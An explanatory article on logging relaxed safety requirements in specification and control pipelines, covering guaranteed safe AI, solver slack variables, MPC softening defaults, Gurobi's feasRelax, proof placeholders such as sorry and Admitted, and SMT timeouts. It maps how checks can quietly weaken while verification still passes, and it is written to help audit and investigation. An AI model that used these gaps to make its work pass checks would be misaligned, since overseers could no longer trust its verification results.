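# Logging relaxed requirements in AI specification pipelines: traceability, tamper evidence and use after an incident

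## What is an AI specification pipeline, and when has a requirement been relaxed?

An AI specification pipeline is the series of steps that turns a stated safety requirement into a formal clause, then into a check or controller based on that clause, and finally into part of a running system. A sentence that a customer or regulator can read becomes software that blocks certain actions or raises an alarm. During this process, the requirement may prove impossible to meet together with the others, or may take too many resources to prove, and a tool or a person then relaxes it. An investigator who later has only the running system and its proof may not be able to tell that this happened.

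The most ambitious version of the idea goes by the name of guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that developers of high-risk systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, and they built that guarantee from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of;
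- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows, by a proof certificate or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Once the system is in use, a run-time monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup controller takes over if any appear.

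In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some rank above others. Outside the scenarios its designers planned for, the car has to meet only a smaller core specification. Anyone reconstructing a crash would need to know which of the two specifications applied at the time.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the agency dropped its plan to pay for specialised AI systems, because frontier models were improving faster than it had expected, and moved its effort to a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. In *Safeguarded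 AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its director, Nora Ammann, expects that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Sceptics doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification for a system that converses with the public. Even if they are right, the record-keeping problem arises in the much narrower pipelines that engineers already run.

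### One requirement, from sentence to alarm

*Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) follows a single requirement for a small passenger-carrying or cargo aircraft, modelled as a four-rotor drone. Strong wind makes the motors draw more current, and if this continues too long, the battery may run out before the aircraft reaches its destination. In plain words, the requirement is that if a motor's current stays above a threshold for 10 seconds while the wind is also above a threshold, the current must return to its threshold within 10 seconds.

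To produce the formal clause, the engineers next enter the sentence into FRET, a NASA tool that accepts requirements in a restricted English with fixed fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. Here the condition becomes `persisted(10, current_consumption > cc_t & wind_speed > ws_t)` and the response becomes `current_consumption <= cc_t`. FRET then translates the requirement into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at which moments.

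A prover or a solver can then work on the clause. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe four case studies in which they did this, including an inspection rover with the requirement "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". FRET can export such a clause as a contract, and the model checker Kind 2 looks for any behaviour of the controller's model that breaks it. The controller then goes into the vehicle. Perez and colleagues took their example straight from the clause to the last stage, the monitor. Two further tools turn the logic into C code, which runs beside the autopilot and publishes an empty message when, and only when, the current breaks the rule. A separate component, which users can switch off, writes the message to a log.

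Farrell and colleagues began an aircraft-engine study with 14 requirements in English and ended with 42 in FRET. They recorded which original each of the 28 new requirements came from. Such a record is a trace link, which connects a requirement to its source, its implementation or its tests. FRET stores the link but, as *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) points out, does not define the parent-child relationship, so a reader cannot tell from the link alone whether the child is as strict as its parent.

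The other detail is that the number 10 in the drone's clause counts time steps, and the generated monitor takes a step each time new data arrives. If the sensors deliver data every two seconds, the current has to stay high for twenty seconds before the clause applies. Slower data therefore loosens the check, even though nobody has changed the requirement or the formula.

### When a requirement counts as relaxed

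A relaxation is any step after which the pipeline enforces or checks a requirement less strictly than its approved text requires. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that write specifications, uses two terms that help make this exact. Let *R<sub>I</sub>* be the set of input-output pairs that the informal requirement accepts and *R<sub>F</sub>* the set that the formal specification accepts. The formal specification is sound if *R<sub>F</sub>* ⊆ *R<sub>I</sub>*, and complete if *R<sub>I</sub>* ⊆ *R<sub>F</sub>*. If we extend these terms from formal text to whole pipelines, a relaxation is a loss of soundness, meaning that the check now accepts at least one behaviour that the approved text rules out. A loss of completeness means that the check now rejects some correct behaviour. One edit can cause both. If an engineer raises the drone's current threshold and also cuts the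 ten seconds to five, the edit is still a relaxation, because it permits some behaviours that were forbidden even though it forbids others that were permitted.

The definition covers accidental changes, such as a mistranslated clause, as well as deliberate concessions. It also covers weaker checking of a clause whose wording hasn't changed, as when a team replaces a proof with a batch of tests. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), tests cover finitely many inputs, run-time checks cover each execution as it happens, and proofs cover every possible input.

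Three other events look similar. Suppose the drone's approved current threshold is 20 amperes.

In an **approved change**, the responsible engineer raises the figure to 25 in the requirement through the project's change procedure, and the clause and monitor are updated to match. The system now fully meets its approved text. If a technician had instead typed 25 into the monitor's settings and left the requirement at 20, that would have been a relaxation. It would still be a relaxation if a manager had signed a waiver, a formal decision to accept that a requirement is not met, because the text would still read 20.

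Suppose that in a gust one motor draws 30 amperes for 25 seconds, and the monitor publishes its message. This is a **violation**, because the aircraft failed a check that had not been relaxed. Relaxations tend to make violations harder to see. For example, a monitor set to 25 publishes nothing at 24, and an engineer reading its log would find no violation.

If a requirement is ambiguous, there is no fixed standard to judge a check against until someone responsible for the requirement decides what it means. One of the engine requirements in Farrell and colleagues' study applies "under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands". In FRET's restricted English, it obliges the controller to satisfy its control objectives but doesn't say whether it must do so at once or after the fault has cleared. In the engine project, the industrial partner reviewed the formalised versions and settled such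 points in meetings.

The engine case also shows how an ambiguity can lead to a silent relaxation, which is one that a tool or a default makes without reporting it to the people responsible for the requirement. When a writer leaves the timing field blank, FRET fills in "eventually", so a controller that recovers its objectives at any later moment satisfies the formula. If the partner had answered "at once" and nobody had then filled in the field, the default would have weakened the requirement.

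### Why something has to give

Some relaxations result from carelessness, but others are forced because requirements that are each easy to satisfy alone can be impossible to satisfy together.

In control engineering, a control barrier function turns a limit on where a vehicle may be into an inequality on what its controller may do at a given instant. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call a collection of such inequalities compatible at a given state if one control input satisfies all of them. They note that most results in the field deal with a single constraint, while real systems have several.

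Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a case small enough to follow by hand. A drone must stay within 500 metres of each of two radio stations, which stand 200 metres apart. It is 450 metres from both and flying away at about 20 metres per second, and it can accelerate or brake by at most 2 m/s² along each axis. To measure how much room is left, Yang and He compute a joint margin,

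γ* = max<sub>u</sub> min<sub>ℓ</sub> (c<sub>ℓ</sub>ᵀu − β<sub>ℓ</sub>),

where *u* ranges over the accelerations the drone can produce and each constraint ℓ has the form c<sub>ℓ</sub>ᵀu ≥ β<sub>ℓ</sub>. In words: choose the acceleration that leaves the worst-off constraint as well off as possible, and see by how much that constraint is still met. A negative value means that no acceleration satisfies them all.

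The margin starts at 12.0 m/s². The ordinary controller picks the permitted command closest to the one the task calls for, which is to keep going, and half a second later the margin is −0.189. Each radio link considered alone still has a positive margin, between 0.148 and 0.343, because braking while swerving towards one station saves that link. But the swerve makes the other link worse, and braking straight back is not quite enough for either.

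Both are hard constraints, meaning that every solution the solver accepts must satisfy them, so the solver's only output is that no solution exists. The drone is still in the air and will do something in the next half second. Engineers often prepare for this with a slack variable, a quantity that lets the solver break a constraint by a measured amount, much as some provers have features that let an unproved claim pass. The mathematics can identify the conflict, and in Yang and He's case it assigns the two links almost equal weight, 0.498 to 0.502, as causes of the failure. But it doesn't determine which link ought to yield, so somebody has to decide that in advance.

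Better design can make these conflicts rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower limits on the outputs are always compatible for a fairly broad class of systems, but their result leaves out limits on the control input, which cause the drone's conflict. Yang and He's remedy looks one step ahead and steers away before the margin runs out. They tested it on four simulated drones that had to keep 10 metres apart and stay within 850 metres of their assigned radio partners while flying out to a ship. The final positions left 10 metres of range to spare. The ordinary controller became infeasible in all 20 runs, about 32 seconds in, while the look-ahead version completed all 20. With the ship 10 per cent closer, both versions completed every run. These simulations cover only one task, and the improved algorithm still returns "FAILURE" when no input satisfies all the constraints, so a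 pipeline still needs a provision for the forced relaxations that remain.

### A proof is relative to its specification

Formal proof does not expose a weakened specification. Suppose *S* is the approved specification and *S′* a weaker one that permits everything *S* permits. Any program that satisfies *S* also satisfies *S′*, so weakening the specification never invalidates the guarantee, and a team that re-runs a capable verifier afterwards should expect it to succeed. The new certificate is valid, but it establishes only that the program satisfies *S′*.

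The standard example, from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), is a requirement to sort a list, with a specification that only requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies that specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The verifier receives only the formal specification, not the English requirement. The *claimcheck* test set includes 182 pairs in the verification language Dafny in which the requirement and the formal contract disagree, in some cases because the contract had lost part of its content, and all 182 pass verification. The builders of the underlying benchmark required every defective example to verify, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. It does show that a program can pass verification when its specification doesn't match the requirement.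 *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) likewise warns that generated C code may pass only against a specification too weak for the intended requirement.

A requirement can also be weakened through assumptions outside its clause. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) states that a checked proof establishes correctness "relative to the formal contract and its assumptions", and in guaranteed safe AI those assumptions include the entire world model. If a modeller assumes that the wind never exceeds its threshold, the drone's current requirement holds trivially for any controller.

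A certificate normally identifies the specification it belongs to, and Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that all parties can audit, so a careful reader could read *S′*. To see that *S′* is weaker, the reader also needs *S*, and needs to know that *S* was the approved specification. Software can help compare the two. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one language model translates the contract back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares that translation with the requirement. On the Dafny examples, which are textbook programs, the tool caught 94.5 per cent of the mismatches and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the faithful contracts. A tool like this can find that a clause is weaker than its source, but neither text records whether somebody chose the weaker clause and had the right to.

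### Four questions for a record

That information has to come from a relaxation record, an entry that a person or system writes when the requirement is relaxed. The entry has to contain the answers to four questions.

- **Which requirement gave way?** The answer needs the approved text or a fixed identifier for it, since the clause in force may no longer resemble it.
- **By what mechanism?** An edited threshold, a solver's slack and a blank timing field leave different amounts of requirement standing.
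- **On whose authority?** For a silent relaxation the honest answer is "nobody's", and an investigator would want to see that written down.
- **Under which specification version?** This means one exact, identifiable state of the whole specification, including the settings that affect its enforcement. For the drone it would have to include the rate at which sensor data arrives. Ammann's thesis plans version control for formal specifications, which would cover part of this.

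Recording a relaxed requirement and protecting that record are separate tasks. If an engineer writes a complete and truthful entry and a colleague deletes it a month later, cryptographic logging can make the deletion detectable. But it protects false entries just as well as true ones, and it has no entry to protect if a tool relaxed a requirement without recording it.

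## By what mechanisms do requirements give way, and what trace does each leave?

Requirements give way inside controllers, solvers, planners, provers and training runs. Some of these produce a named number for each broken constraint, while others leave no trace. In many, the information needed for a relaxation record exists only briefly, sometimes for a few milliseconds, and is lost unless an engineer has written code to save it.

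### Slack variables, and the weights behind them

Suppose a controller has to pick a single command *u*. One requirement sets a floor, *u* ≥ 2, another sets a ceiling, *u* ≤ 1, and the task on its own would call for *u* = 0. If both limits are hard constraints, the solver can only return an infeasible status. An engineer who needs a command anyway adds two slack variables, *s*<sub>1</sub> for the floor and *s*<sub>2</sub> for the ceiling, neither of them negative, and has the solver minimise

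u² + p<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub>², subject to u ≥ 2 − s<sub>1</sub> and u ≤ 1 + s<sub>2</sub>.

The term *u*² stands for the task, which pulls the command towards 0, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the penalty weights. As long as *p*<sub>1</sub> is at least 1, the best command lies between 1 and 2, so it misses the floor by 2 − *u* and overshoots the ceiling by *u* − 1. Putting those two amounts in place of the slacks and setting the derivative to zero gives

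u = (2p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>) / (1 + p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>).

With both weights at 1,000, the command is about 1.5 and each limit gives way by about half a unit. With 9,000 on the floor and 1,000 on the ceiling, the command is about 1.9, so the floor gives way by about 0.1 and the ceiling by about 0.9. Swapping the weights moves the command to about 1.1. The text of the two requirements is the same in all three cases, so only the weights determine how far each gives way. In *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about real controllers and add that choosing the weights gets harder as the number of slack variables grows.

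The result depends on the penalty's formula as well as its weights. If the engineer penalizes *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> instead of their squares, equal weights of 1,000 no longer divide the conflict evenly. The total penalty is the same anywhere between 1 and 2, so the task's small pull moves the command to exactly 1, and the floor gives way by the full amount. With weights of 9,000 and 1,000, the command lands on exactly 2 and the ceiling gives way instead. A log that recorded the weights without the formula would therefore mislead its reader.

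Squared penalties also relax requirements that could have been met in full. Without the ceiling, *u* = 2 is available, but a squared penalty with a weight of 1,000 still gives a command of about 1.998, because so small a violation adds less to the penalty than it improves the task objective. A penalty on the slack itself, rather than on its square, avoids this if its weight is large enough. *Robot Safe Planning In Dynamic Environments Based On Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the weight must exceed the size of the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the task would gain if the hard constraint moved by a small amount. In the toy problem that multiplier is 4, so any weight above 4 returns exactly 2.

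For a robot among moving obstacles, the multiplier changes with the robot's state, and Lu and colleagues say its maximum is not easy to determine. They estimate the required weight by sampling starting states, computing the weight each one needs and keeping the largest. A state outside the sample could still need a larger weight, in which case the robot could break a limit it was able to respect. Lu and colleagues also point out that once the hard problem is infeasible, the softened solution may not satisfy the original constraints, and they add a hard constraint on a single step to recover some safety.

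For each control step, a useful record needs the slack values, the weights and the form of the penalty. It should also state whether the hard version of the problem had a solution, which the solver doesn't check when it solves the softened version. Without that, an investigator can't tell whether the relaxation was forced or occurred only because the weights penalized it lightly.

Some fast algorithms produce no slack value to log. Perne, Gerkšič and Pregelj obtain the soft-constrained solution without explicitly introducing slack variables, and Richards, in *Fast Model Predictive Control with Soft Constraints*, builds a smooth approximation of the penalty into the objective. In both designs, a logger must compute the violation afterwards from the returned command and the original limits.

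A log can also record relaxations that never happened. *Accelerating soft-constrained MPC for linear systems* (2024) describes controllers that drop some constraints from the problem at every step to save time. In the version for hard constraints, this leaves the closed-loop behaviour unchanged, so no requirement has been relaxed in the sense used here. A log that only counted the constraints reaching the solver would record a relaxation at almost every step.

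### What a control toolbox softens by default

The controllers in most of these papers use model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the controller predicts the system's behaviour over a set horizon, solves an optimisation problem over that horizon, applies the first command and then repeats the process. MATLAB's MPC toolbox is a convenient place to see what an engineer gets by default.

According to MathWorks' *Specify Constraints*, each limit has a softness value called "equal concern for relaxation" (ECR). Zero makes the limit hard, 1 gives average softness and 20 makes it very soft. The scale runs opposite to a penalty weight, where a larger number means a stricter limit. By default, limits on the commands themselves are hard, while limits on the system's outputs are soft. Safety requirements usually concern outputs, such as temperature, position or speed. In a MathWorks tutorial,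 the user enters a maximum of 0.15 for an output and gets a soft limit. To make it hard, the user has to open a separate dialog for softening settings and enter 0. MathWorks also documents a default ECR of 1 for all custom constraints that combine several variables, so these are soft unless the user specifies otherwise.

MathWorks' documentation contradicts itself about limits on how fast a command may change. *Specify Constraints* lists them as soft by default, but *mpc*, the reference page for the same controller, lists them as hard. An investigator should therefore read the softness value from the deployed controller rather than infer it from a manual. As in MATLAB, state constraints in JuliaHub's software "are soft by default if enabled", according to a comment in the example code in *Model-Predictive Control (MPC)*.

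There are good reasons for these defaults. According to MathWorks, when a hard limit makes the problem infeasible, the controller returns an error status and repeats its previous command. If the cause persists, this can go on indefinitely and lead to a loss of control. Disturbances can also push an output over its limit whatever the controller does. The advice to soften every output limit therefore seems right to me as control engineering. The problem is that the person who wrote "shall never exceed" may not know that the tool now allows violations and only penalizes them.

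The toolbox also uses one global slack variable for all the soft constraints at all the predicted steps, according to Rawding (2021) in *MPC*, a thread on the MathWorks user forum. Two outputs over ten steps would otherwise need twenty slack variables, and each would enlarge the problem the controller must solve in real time. Rawding says the drawback is that the method concentrates on the worst violation.

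For record-keeping there is a further price. Apply the scheme to the floor and ceiling from before, with a single slack ε and softness values *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub>:

u ≥ 2 − εV<sub>1</sub> and u ≤ 1 + εV<sub>2</sub>.

According to the user post *What is the idea behind mpcobject.Weight.ECR?*, the overall penalty on ε defaults to 100,000. A penalty that large makes the solver choose the smallest ε the two limits allow, which is 1/(V<sub>1</sub> + V<sub>2</sub>). If the floor has softness 1 and the ceiling 9, ε is 0.1, the command is 1.9 and the ceiling gives way by 0.9. Swapping the two softness values leaves ε at 0.1, but the command becomes 1.1 and the floor gives way by 0.9. A log that records only the slack value ε would have the same entry in both cases.

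MathWorks' *mpcmoveCodeGeneration* documents the function that engineers compile into a deployed controller. The function returns the command and the controller's updated state, but it returns the slack and the solver's status code only if the caller requests a third output. The example loop requests only two outputs, so an engineer who copied it would discard both the slack and the status code. When the problem is infeasible, the function returns the last successful command, and nothing in the command itself distinguishes it from any other. If the solver runs out of iterations, a setting determines whether the function returns the last successful command or the unfinished solution.

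The same function accepts new limits and a new slack weight at every step, so a calling program can raise an output's maximum during operation without changing the controller's stored configuration. An investigator reading a copy of that configuration would then see a limit that was not in force. The record therefore has to include the limits and weights the function received. It also needs the measured output, because the solver works on predictions, and MathWorks warns that a feasible solution does not guarantee that the real plant will respect even the hard constraints.

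### Controllers that rank or select constraints

Several groups have tried to replace tuned weights with an explicit order. In *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) take two conflicting safety conditions, assume that one matters more, keep it strict and relax the other as little as possible. They tested the method on a four-legged robot that walked to a goal through regions with different levels of danger. The ranking determines which condition stays strict, but weights still set the trade-off between the relaxed condition and the commanded motion. The robot's behaviour was so sensitive to these weights that Lee and colleagues added a sampling procedure to choose them. A complete log therefore includes the weights as well as the ranking.

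Quan and colleagues have the designer fill in a matrix of zeros and ones that marks which constraints may be relaxed. Because the designer decides this in advance, the matrix is close to a written authorisation. The controller then computes the smallest relaxation, under preset priorities, that keeps the collision-avoidance constraints intact, and plans its motion within the relaxed limits. Solving two optimisation problems at each step may take too long, so they train a neural network to approximate the relaxation. The network then sets how far each limit moves, so a specification version would have to identify the network's exact weights.

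*Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rousseas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that comes closest to producing its own log. The controller carries a vector with one entry per constraint, 1 if it enforces the constraint and 0 if it disregards it, and the entries for hard constraints are always 1. Rousseas, Lee and colleagues object to slack variables because they conflate how many constraints hold with how badly the others fail, so a solver may violate many constraints slightly when it could have fully satisfied most of them. Saving the vector at each step would show which requirements gave way but not by how much, since a disregarded constraint drops out of the problem entirely and no penalty limits its violation. The method also assumes that the hard constraints never conflict with one another, and finding the largest set of compatible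 constraints is hard enough in general that practical algorithms approximate it.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) separates relaxation from the task more cleanly, for a system with a learned controller. Its safety filter changes the learned controller's proposed command as little as possible to keep the system within its limits. When the limits can't all hold, a separate optimisation first finds the smallest slacks that restore a solution, keeping the actuator limits hard, and the filter then chooses a command. The task doesn't affect the size of the slacks. In the simplest form of the scheme, the slacks are zero whenever the original problem has a solution, so a non-zero slack means that some relaxation was unavoidable under the model. The full version tightens the limits along the prediction to guarantee recovery, so a small slack may use up only part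 of that extra margin and leave the original limit intact.

### Solvers that relax a model, and solvers that explain the conflict

General-purpose solvers relax constraints more bluntly. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* documents `feasRelax`, a routine in a widely used commercial optimiser that adds slack to a model with no solution until it has one. The caller chooses which constraints and bounds can be relaxed, the penalty for each violation, and whether the solver minimises the sum of the violations, the sum of their squares or their number.

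Gurobi's example has three requirements that can't all hold: *x* equals *y*, *x* is at most 2, and *y* is at least 3. The model also requires *x* to be a whole number of at least 1. Which requirements give way depends on the solver's options. If the solver minimises the sum of violations, the smallest total is 1, and breaking any one of the three by 1 achieves it, so the requirements don't settle which should give way. If it minimises the sum of squared violations, *x* stays at 2, *y* becomes 2.5, and two requirements are each broken by 0.5. With the `minrelax` option, the solver holds the total violation at its minimum and then returns to the original objective, which here is to minimise *x* + *y*. The result is *x* = *y* = 2, which breaks the lower limit on *y*. The task objective then determines which requirement gives way, although it has nothing to do with safety.

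Gurobi describes the routine as destructive because it changes the model it is called on. Unless the caller made a copy, the original constraints are no longer in memory afterwards. An example in Gurobi's documentation for an older release uses a single line of code to call the relaxation whenever the model's status is infeasible. The simplified call applies the same penalty of 1.0 to relaxing any constraint in the chosen class, whether it is a safety limit or a preference. It returns a single number, which is zero without `minrelax` and the total penalty for the relaxation with it.

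A program can read the details of a relaxation after solving, because Gurobi gives the artificial variables systematic names. For example, `ArtL_y` holds the amount by which the lower bound on *y* gave way. Not every user knows this, and one asked on the support forum, in *retrieve changes after model.FeasRelax()*, how to find out what the routine had altered. If the modeller leaves a constraint unnamed, Gurobi labels it by its row number, which means little once someone has edited the model. The record should also include the solver's version, because Gurobi acknowledges that in versions 9.0.0 to 9.0.3 the routine did not properly modify the objective of models with several objectives. The person who turns relaxation on may never see the solver. *FeasRelax (Feasibility Relaxation)* describes how users of AIMMS, a modelling system that sits on top of Gurobi, enable it with penalty values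 and a project option.

The record is better if the engineer asks the solver to explain a conflict before asking it for a repair. Gurobi can compute an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, a set of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. In the example, this set consists of the three statements above and does not include the lower bound on *x*. The counterpart in logical solvers is an unsatisfiable core. The engineer names each clause, and if no assignment satisfies them all, the solver returns the names of a subset that is already contradictory.

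A core is good evidence that a relaxation was forced, and it connects the conflict to requirement identifiers if the engineer used those as names. It has limits that a reader of the log should know about:

- A model can contain several separate conflicts, and one core describes only one of them.
- Many solvers don't guarantee that the core is as small as possible, so it may name clauses that had nothing to do with the conflict.
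- In SMT solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic and other theories, a clause without a name can take part in the conflict and still be missing from the list.

The core also doesn't determine which of its members to relax. With soft assertions, the solver chooses. In MaxSAT, and in SMT solvers such as Z3, the user marks some clauses as hard and assigns weights to the others, and the solver satisfies every hard clause while minimizing the total weight of broken soft clauses. In Z3, the default weight is 1. The solver returns `sat` whether it broke none of the soft clauses or all of them, so a script that checks only for `sat` will miss the relaxation. The solver can also report the total penalty, but different sets of broken clauses can have the same total, so a program has to evaluate each soft clause against the returned solution to learn which ones failed.

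This arithmetic can surprise the people who wrote the requirements. Weights add up, so a solver will break a safety rule with weight 10 if the alternative is breaking eleven comfort rules with weight 1 each. The penalty for breaking a clause is also the same however badly it fails. If the floor *u* ≥ 2 and the ceiling *u* ≤ 1 are both soft assertions, a solver that drops the ceiling may return 2 or 2,000 for the same penalty.

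### Plans that break the least important rule

The same conflict arises when a planner chooses a whole trajectory. Rousseas and colleagues describe earlier work on road vehicles in which the planner minimises a "level of unsafety" when no route obeys every rule. A common measure of this kind adds up how long each trajectory breaks each rule. The planner then compares trajectories on the most important rule before considering the next.

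Suppose a parked van blocks most of a self-driving car's lane. The car can cross the solid centre line for four seconds, or it can stay in the lane and pass the van with less than the required clearance for two seconds. If the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the planner crosses the line, because doing so keeps the required clearance throughout. If the planner instead added up the seconds of violation without ranking the rules, it would stay in the lane, because two seconds is less than four. The ranking is therefore part of the specification, and editing it can relax a rule whose text has not changed.

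The planner normally outputs only a trajectory. During the search, it calculates how long a route breaks each rule and scores the routes it rejects, but it doesn't have to output either. An investigator would want the chosen plan's violation score for each rule, the priority order the planner used, and the best alternative it rejected. The alternative matters because a sampling-based planner may fail to find a legal route either because none exists or because it ran out of time, and the two cases lead to different conclusions about fault.

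### Specifications repaired before anything runs

Some tools generate a controller directly from a temporal logic specification. The engineer supplies assumptions about the environment, *A*, and guarantees that the controller must deliver, *G*, and the tool looks for a controller that satisfies *A* → *G* however the environment behaves. If no such controller exists, the specification is unrealisable. The tool can often produce a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to make any controller violate the specification, and some tools can also find a small subset of the guarantees that is unrealisable on its own.

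For the drone's motor-current requirement, the counter-strategy might be a gust that never stops. An engineer can repair the specification by weakening the guarantee, for instance from "within 10 seconds" to "eventually", or by adding an assumption *B* that no gust lasts longer than five seconds. With *B* added, the tool works on (*A* and *B*) → *G*, which is weaker than the original specification. If the approved text doesn't specify how long gusts can last, adding *B* is a relaxation, just as weakening the guarantee is.

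An added assumption is much harder to spot than a weakened guarantee, which shows up as a changed line when a reviewer compares versions. Adding an assumption leaves every guarantee as the customer approved it, so a reviewer who compares only the guarantees will find no difference. Tools that propose assumptions automatically can make this worse, because the easiest assumption to find may be one that no real environment satisfies, or one that the controller itself can cause to fail. In either case, a controller could satisfy the formula without ever delivering the guarantee.

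If the team keeps its specifications in version control, it will preserve the new line but not the reason for it. To preserve the reason, the team also needs to record the counter-strategy, the candidate repairs that the tool offered, and the name of the person who accepted this one. The team should also monitor the assumption once the system runs. If a gust lasts eight seconds, the controller's guarantee no longer applies, and only a log of the wind would show that.

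### Gaps in proofs

All proof tools let engineers move on from a step that nobody has proved. Engineers could hardly write a long proof otherwise. The tools differ mainly in how visible the gap remains afterwards.

In Lean, a proof assistant, the word `sorry` stands in for any missing proof. Lean warns that the declaration uses `sorry` but still compiles the file, and other theorems can build on the unproved one. A user can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and this triggers no warning. In Rocq, formerly Coq, the command `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof and stores its statement as an axiom. In Dafny, an `assume` statement makes the verifier take a condition as true from that line on.

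Each of the three has an audit command, but the commands don't do the same job:

- Lean's `#print axioms` takes one theorem and lists every axiom that its proof rests on, directly or through other theorems. A `sorry` anywhere in that chain appears as `sorryAx`. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms, so anything beyond those deserves a question.
- Rocq's `Print Assumptions` also follows the dependencies of one theorem. It lists an admitted lemma among the axioms, under the lemma's own name, so the reader can't tell from the list whether someone adopted the statement deliberately or ran out of time.
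- `dafny audit` scans source code instead of tracing one result. It reports `assume` statements, declarations marked as axioms, contracts on external code that Dafny can't check, and definitions for which someone switched verification off. It doesn't work out which top-level guarantees depend on each finding.

All three miss a requirement that was weakened in the theorem statement. If an engineer adds the assumption of light wind to the drone's theorem as a hypothesis, the proof is complete and valid, and `#print axioms` lists nothing unusual. In Dafny the same condition would be a `requires` clause, which the audit would not flag because such clauses are a normal part of a contract. The audit would miss the mismatched contracts that Amster and colleagues collected for the same reason.

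The commands also don't cover anything outside the proof. Lean lets a programmer attach a different, faster implementation to a function, and the compiled program runs that implementation instead of the definition the theorem describes. `#print axioms` doesn't list the substitution. Turning off Dafny's verification on the command line leaves no mark in the source for an audit to find. So the record should hold the audit's output for each top-level theorem, the full text of the theorem, the tool's version and the exact build command.

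Bounded checking leaves a different kind of gap, because it can miss faults that appear only after many passes through a loop. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, copies out each loop body a fixed number of times. If a loop in a battery monitor can run ten times and the fault appears on the eighth pass, a bound of five misses it. An extra check, the unwinding assertion, fails whenever a loop could run past the bound, showing that the bound was too small. Without this check, CBMC discards the longer runs and reports success. The check has been on by default since version 6, though users can disable it, and older versions left it off unless the user asked for it. A record of "verification successful" therefore also needs to include the CBMC version, the bound and whether the check was on.

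Timeouts are the simplest gap and may be the easiest to create by accident. To prove a claim, many verifiers use an SMT solver to check whether its negation can hold. `unsat` means the claim is proved, and `sat` means the solver found a counterexample. If the solver runs out of time or cannot decide, it returns `unknown`. A build script that stops only on a counterexample will treat `unknown` as a pass. The pipeline has then stopped checking the clause, even though nobody edited a requirement and the verifier reported its result correctly. Whether this happens can vary with the load on the build server. Teams can close the gap by accepting only `unsat` and by saving the solver's actual answer, time limit and version instead of just a pass or fail.

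### Training with penalties

A learned controller may have no constraint for a solver to soften. In reinforcement learning, developers train a policy by rewarding good outcomes over many simulated runs, and they usually turn a safety requirement into a cost. For the drone, the cost *c* could be 1 at every time step in which the current exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise. Training then aims for

maximum E[Σ r<sub>t</sub>], subject to E[Σ c<sub>t</sub>] ≤ d,

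where *r* is the reward, *d* is a budget, the sums run over the steps of a run and E is the average over runs. In practice the algorithm maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The developer either fixes the weight λ or lets the algorithm raise it while the average cost is over budget and lower it otherwise.

The requirement applied to every state, but the training target is an average. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps and the budget allows an average of 10 steps over the limit per run. A policy that breaks the limit for 10 steps in every run meets the target, and so does one that stays within the limit for 99 runs and breaks it for all 1,000 steps of the hundredth. The two policies have the same average, but the difference between them matters greatly for a motor that overheats.

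Many algorithms also discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1 per cent as much as one at the start, since 0.99<sup>500</sup> is about 0.0066. A budget of zero would in principle restore the original requirement, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they practically never occur. But training estimates the average from a finite number of simulated runs, which may not include a rare violation.

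By default, training leaves a configuration file and a curve of average cost, if the team keeps them. The finished network contains no clause to compare with the approved text. A record of this relaxation must include the original requirement alongside the cost function, the budget, the discount factor and the history of λ. It should also report the worst run in testing and the longest unbroken violation, which an average hides. Adding a run-time filter like Wabersich and Zeilinger's restores a check on individual states and produces a slack value that engineers can log.

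### Default traces side by side

The table assumes that nobody has added logging beyond what the tool provides.

| Mechanism | Who or what sets it | Trace by default | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slack variables | Engineer's weights and penalty formula | Slack values in the solver's solution, for one step | Slacks at each step, weights, formula, whether the hard problem had a solution |
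| MATLAB's shared slack | Toolbox defaults, softness values, run-time inputs | Slack and status in an optional output | Softness values, limits in force at that step, measured output |
| Ranked or selected constraints | Designer's ranking, sometimes a trained network | Ranking in the design; on/off vector or slacks in memory | The choice at each step, size of each violation, network version |
| Gurobi's `feasRelax` | Calling program's options and costs | Altered model; one number returned; named variables in the solution | Original model, conflicting set, each violation, solver version |
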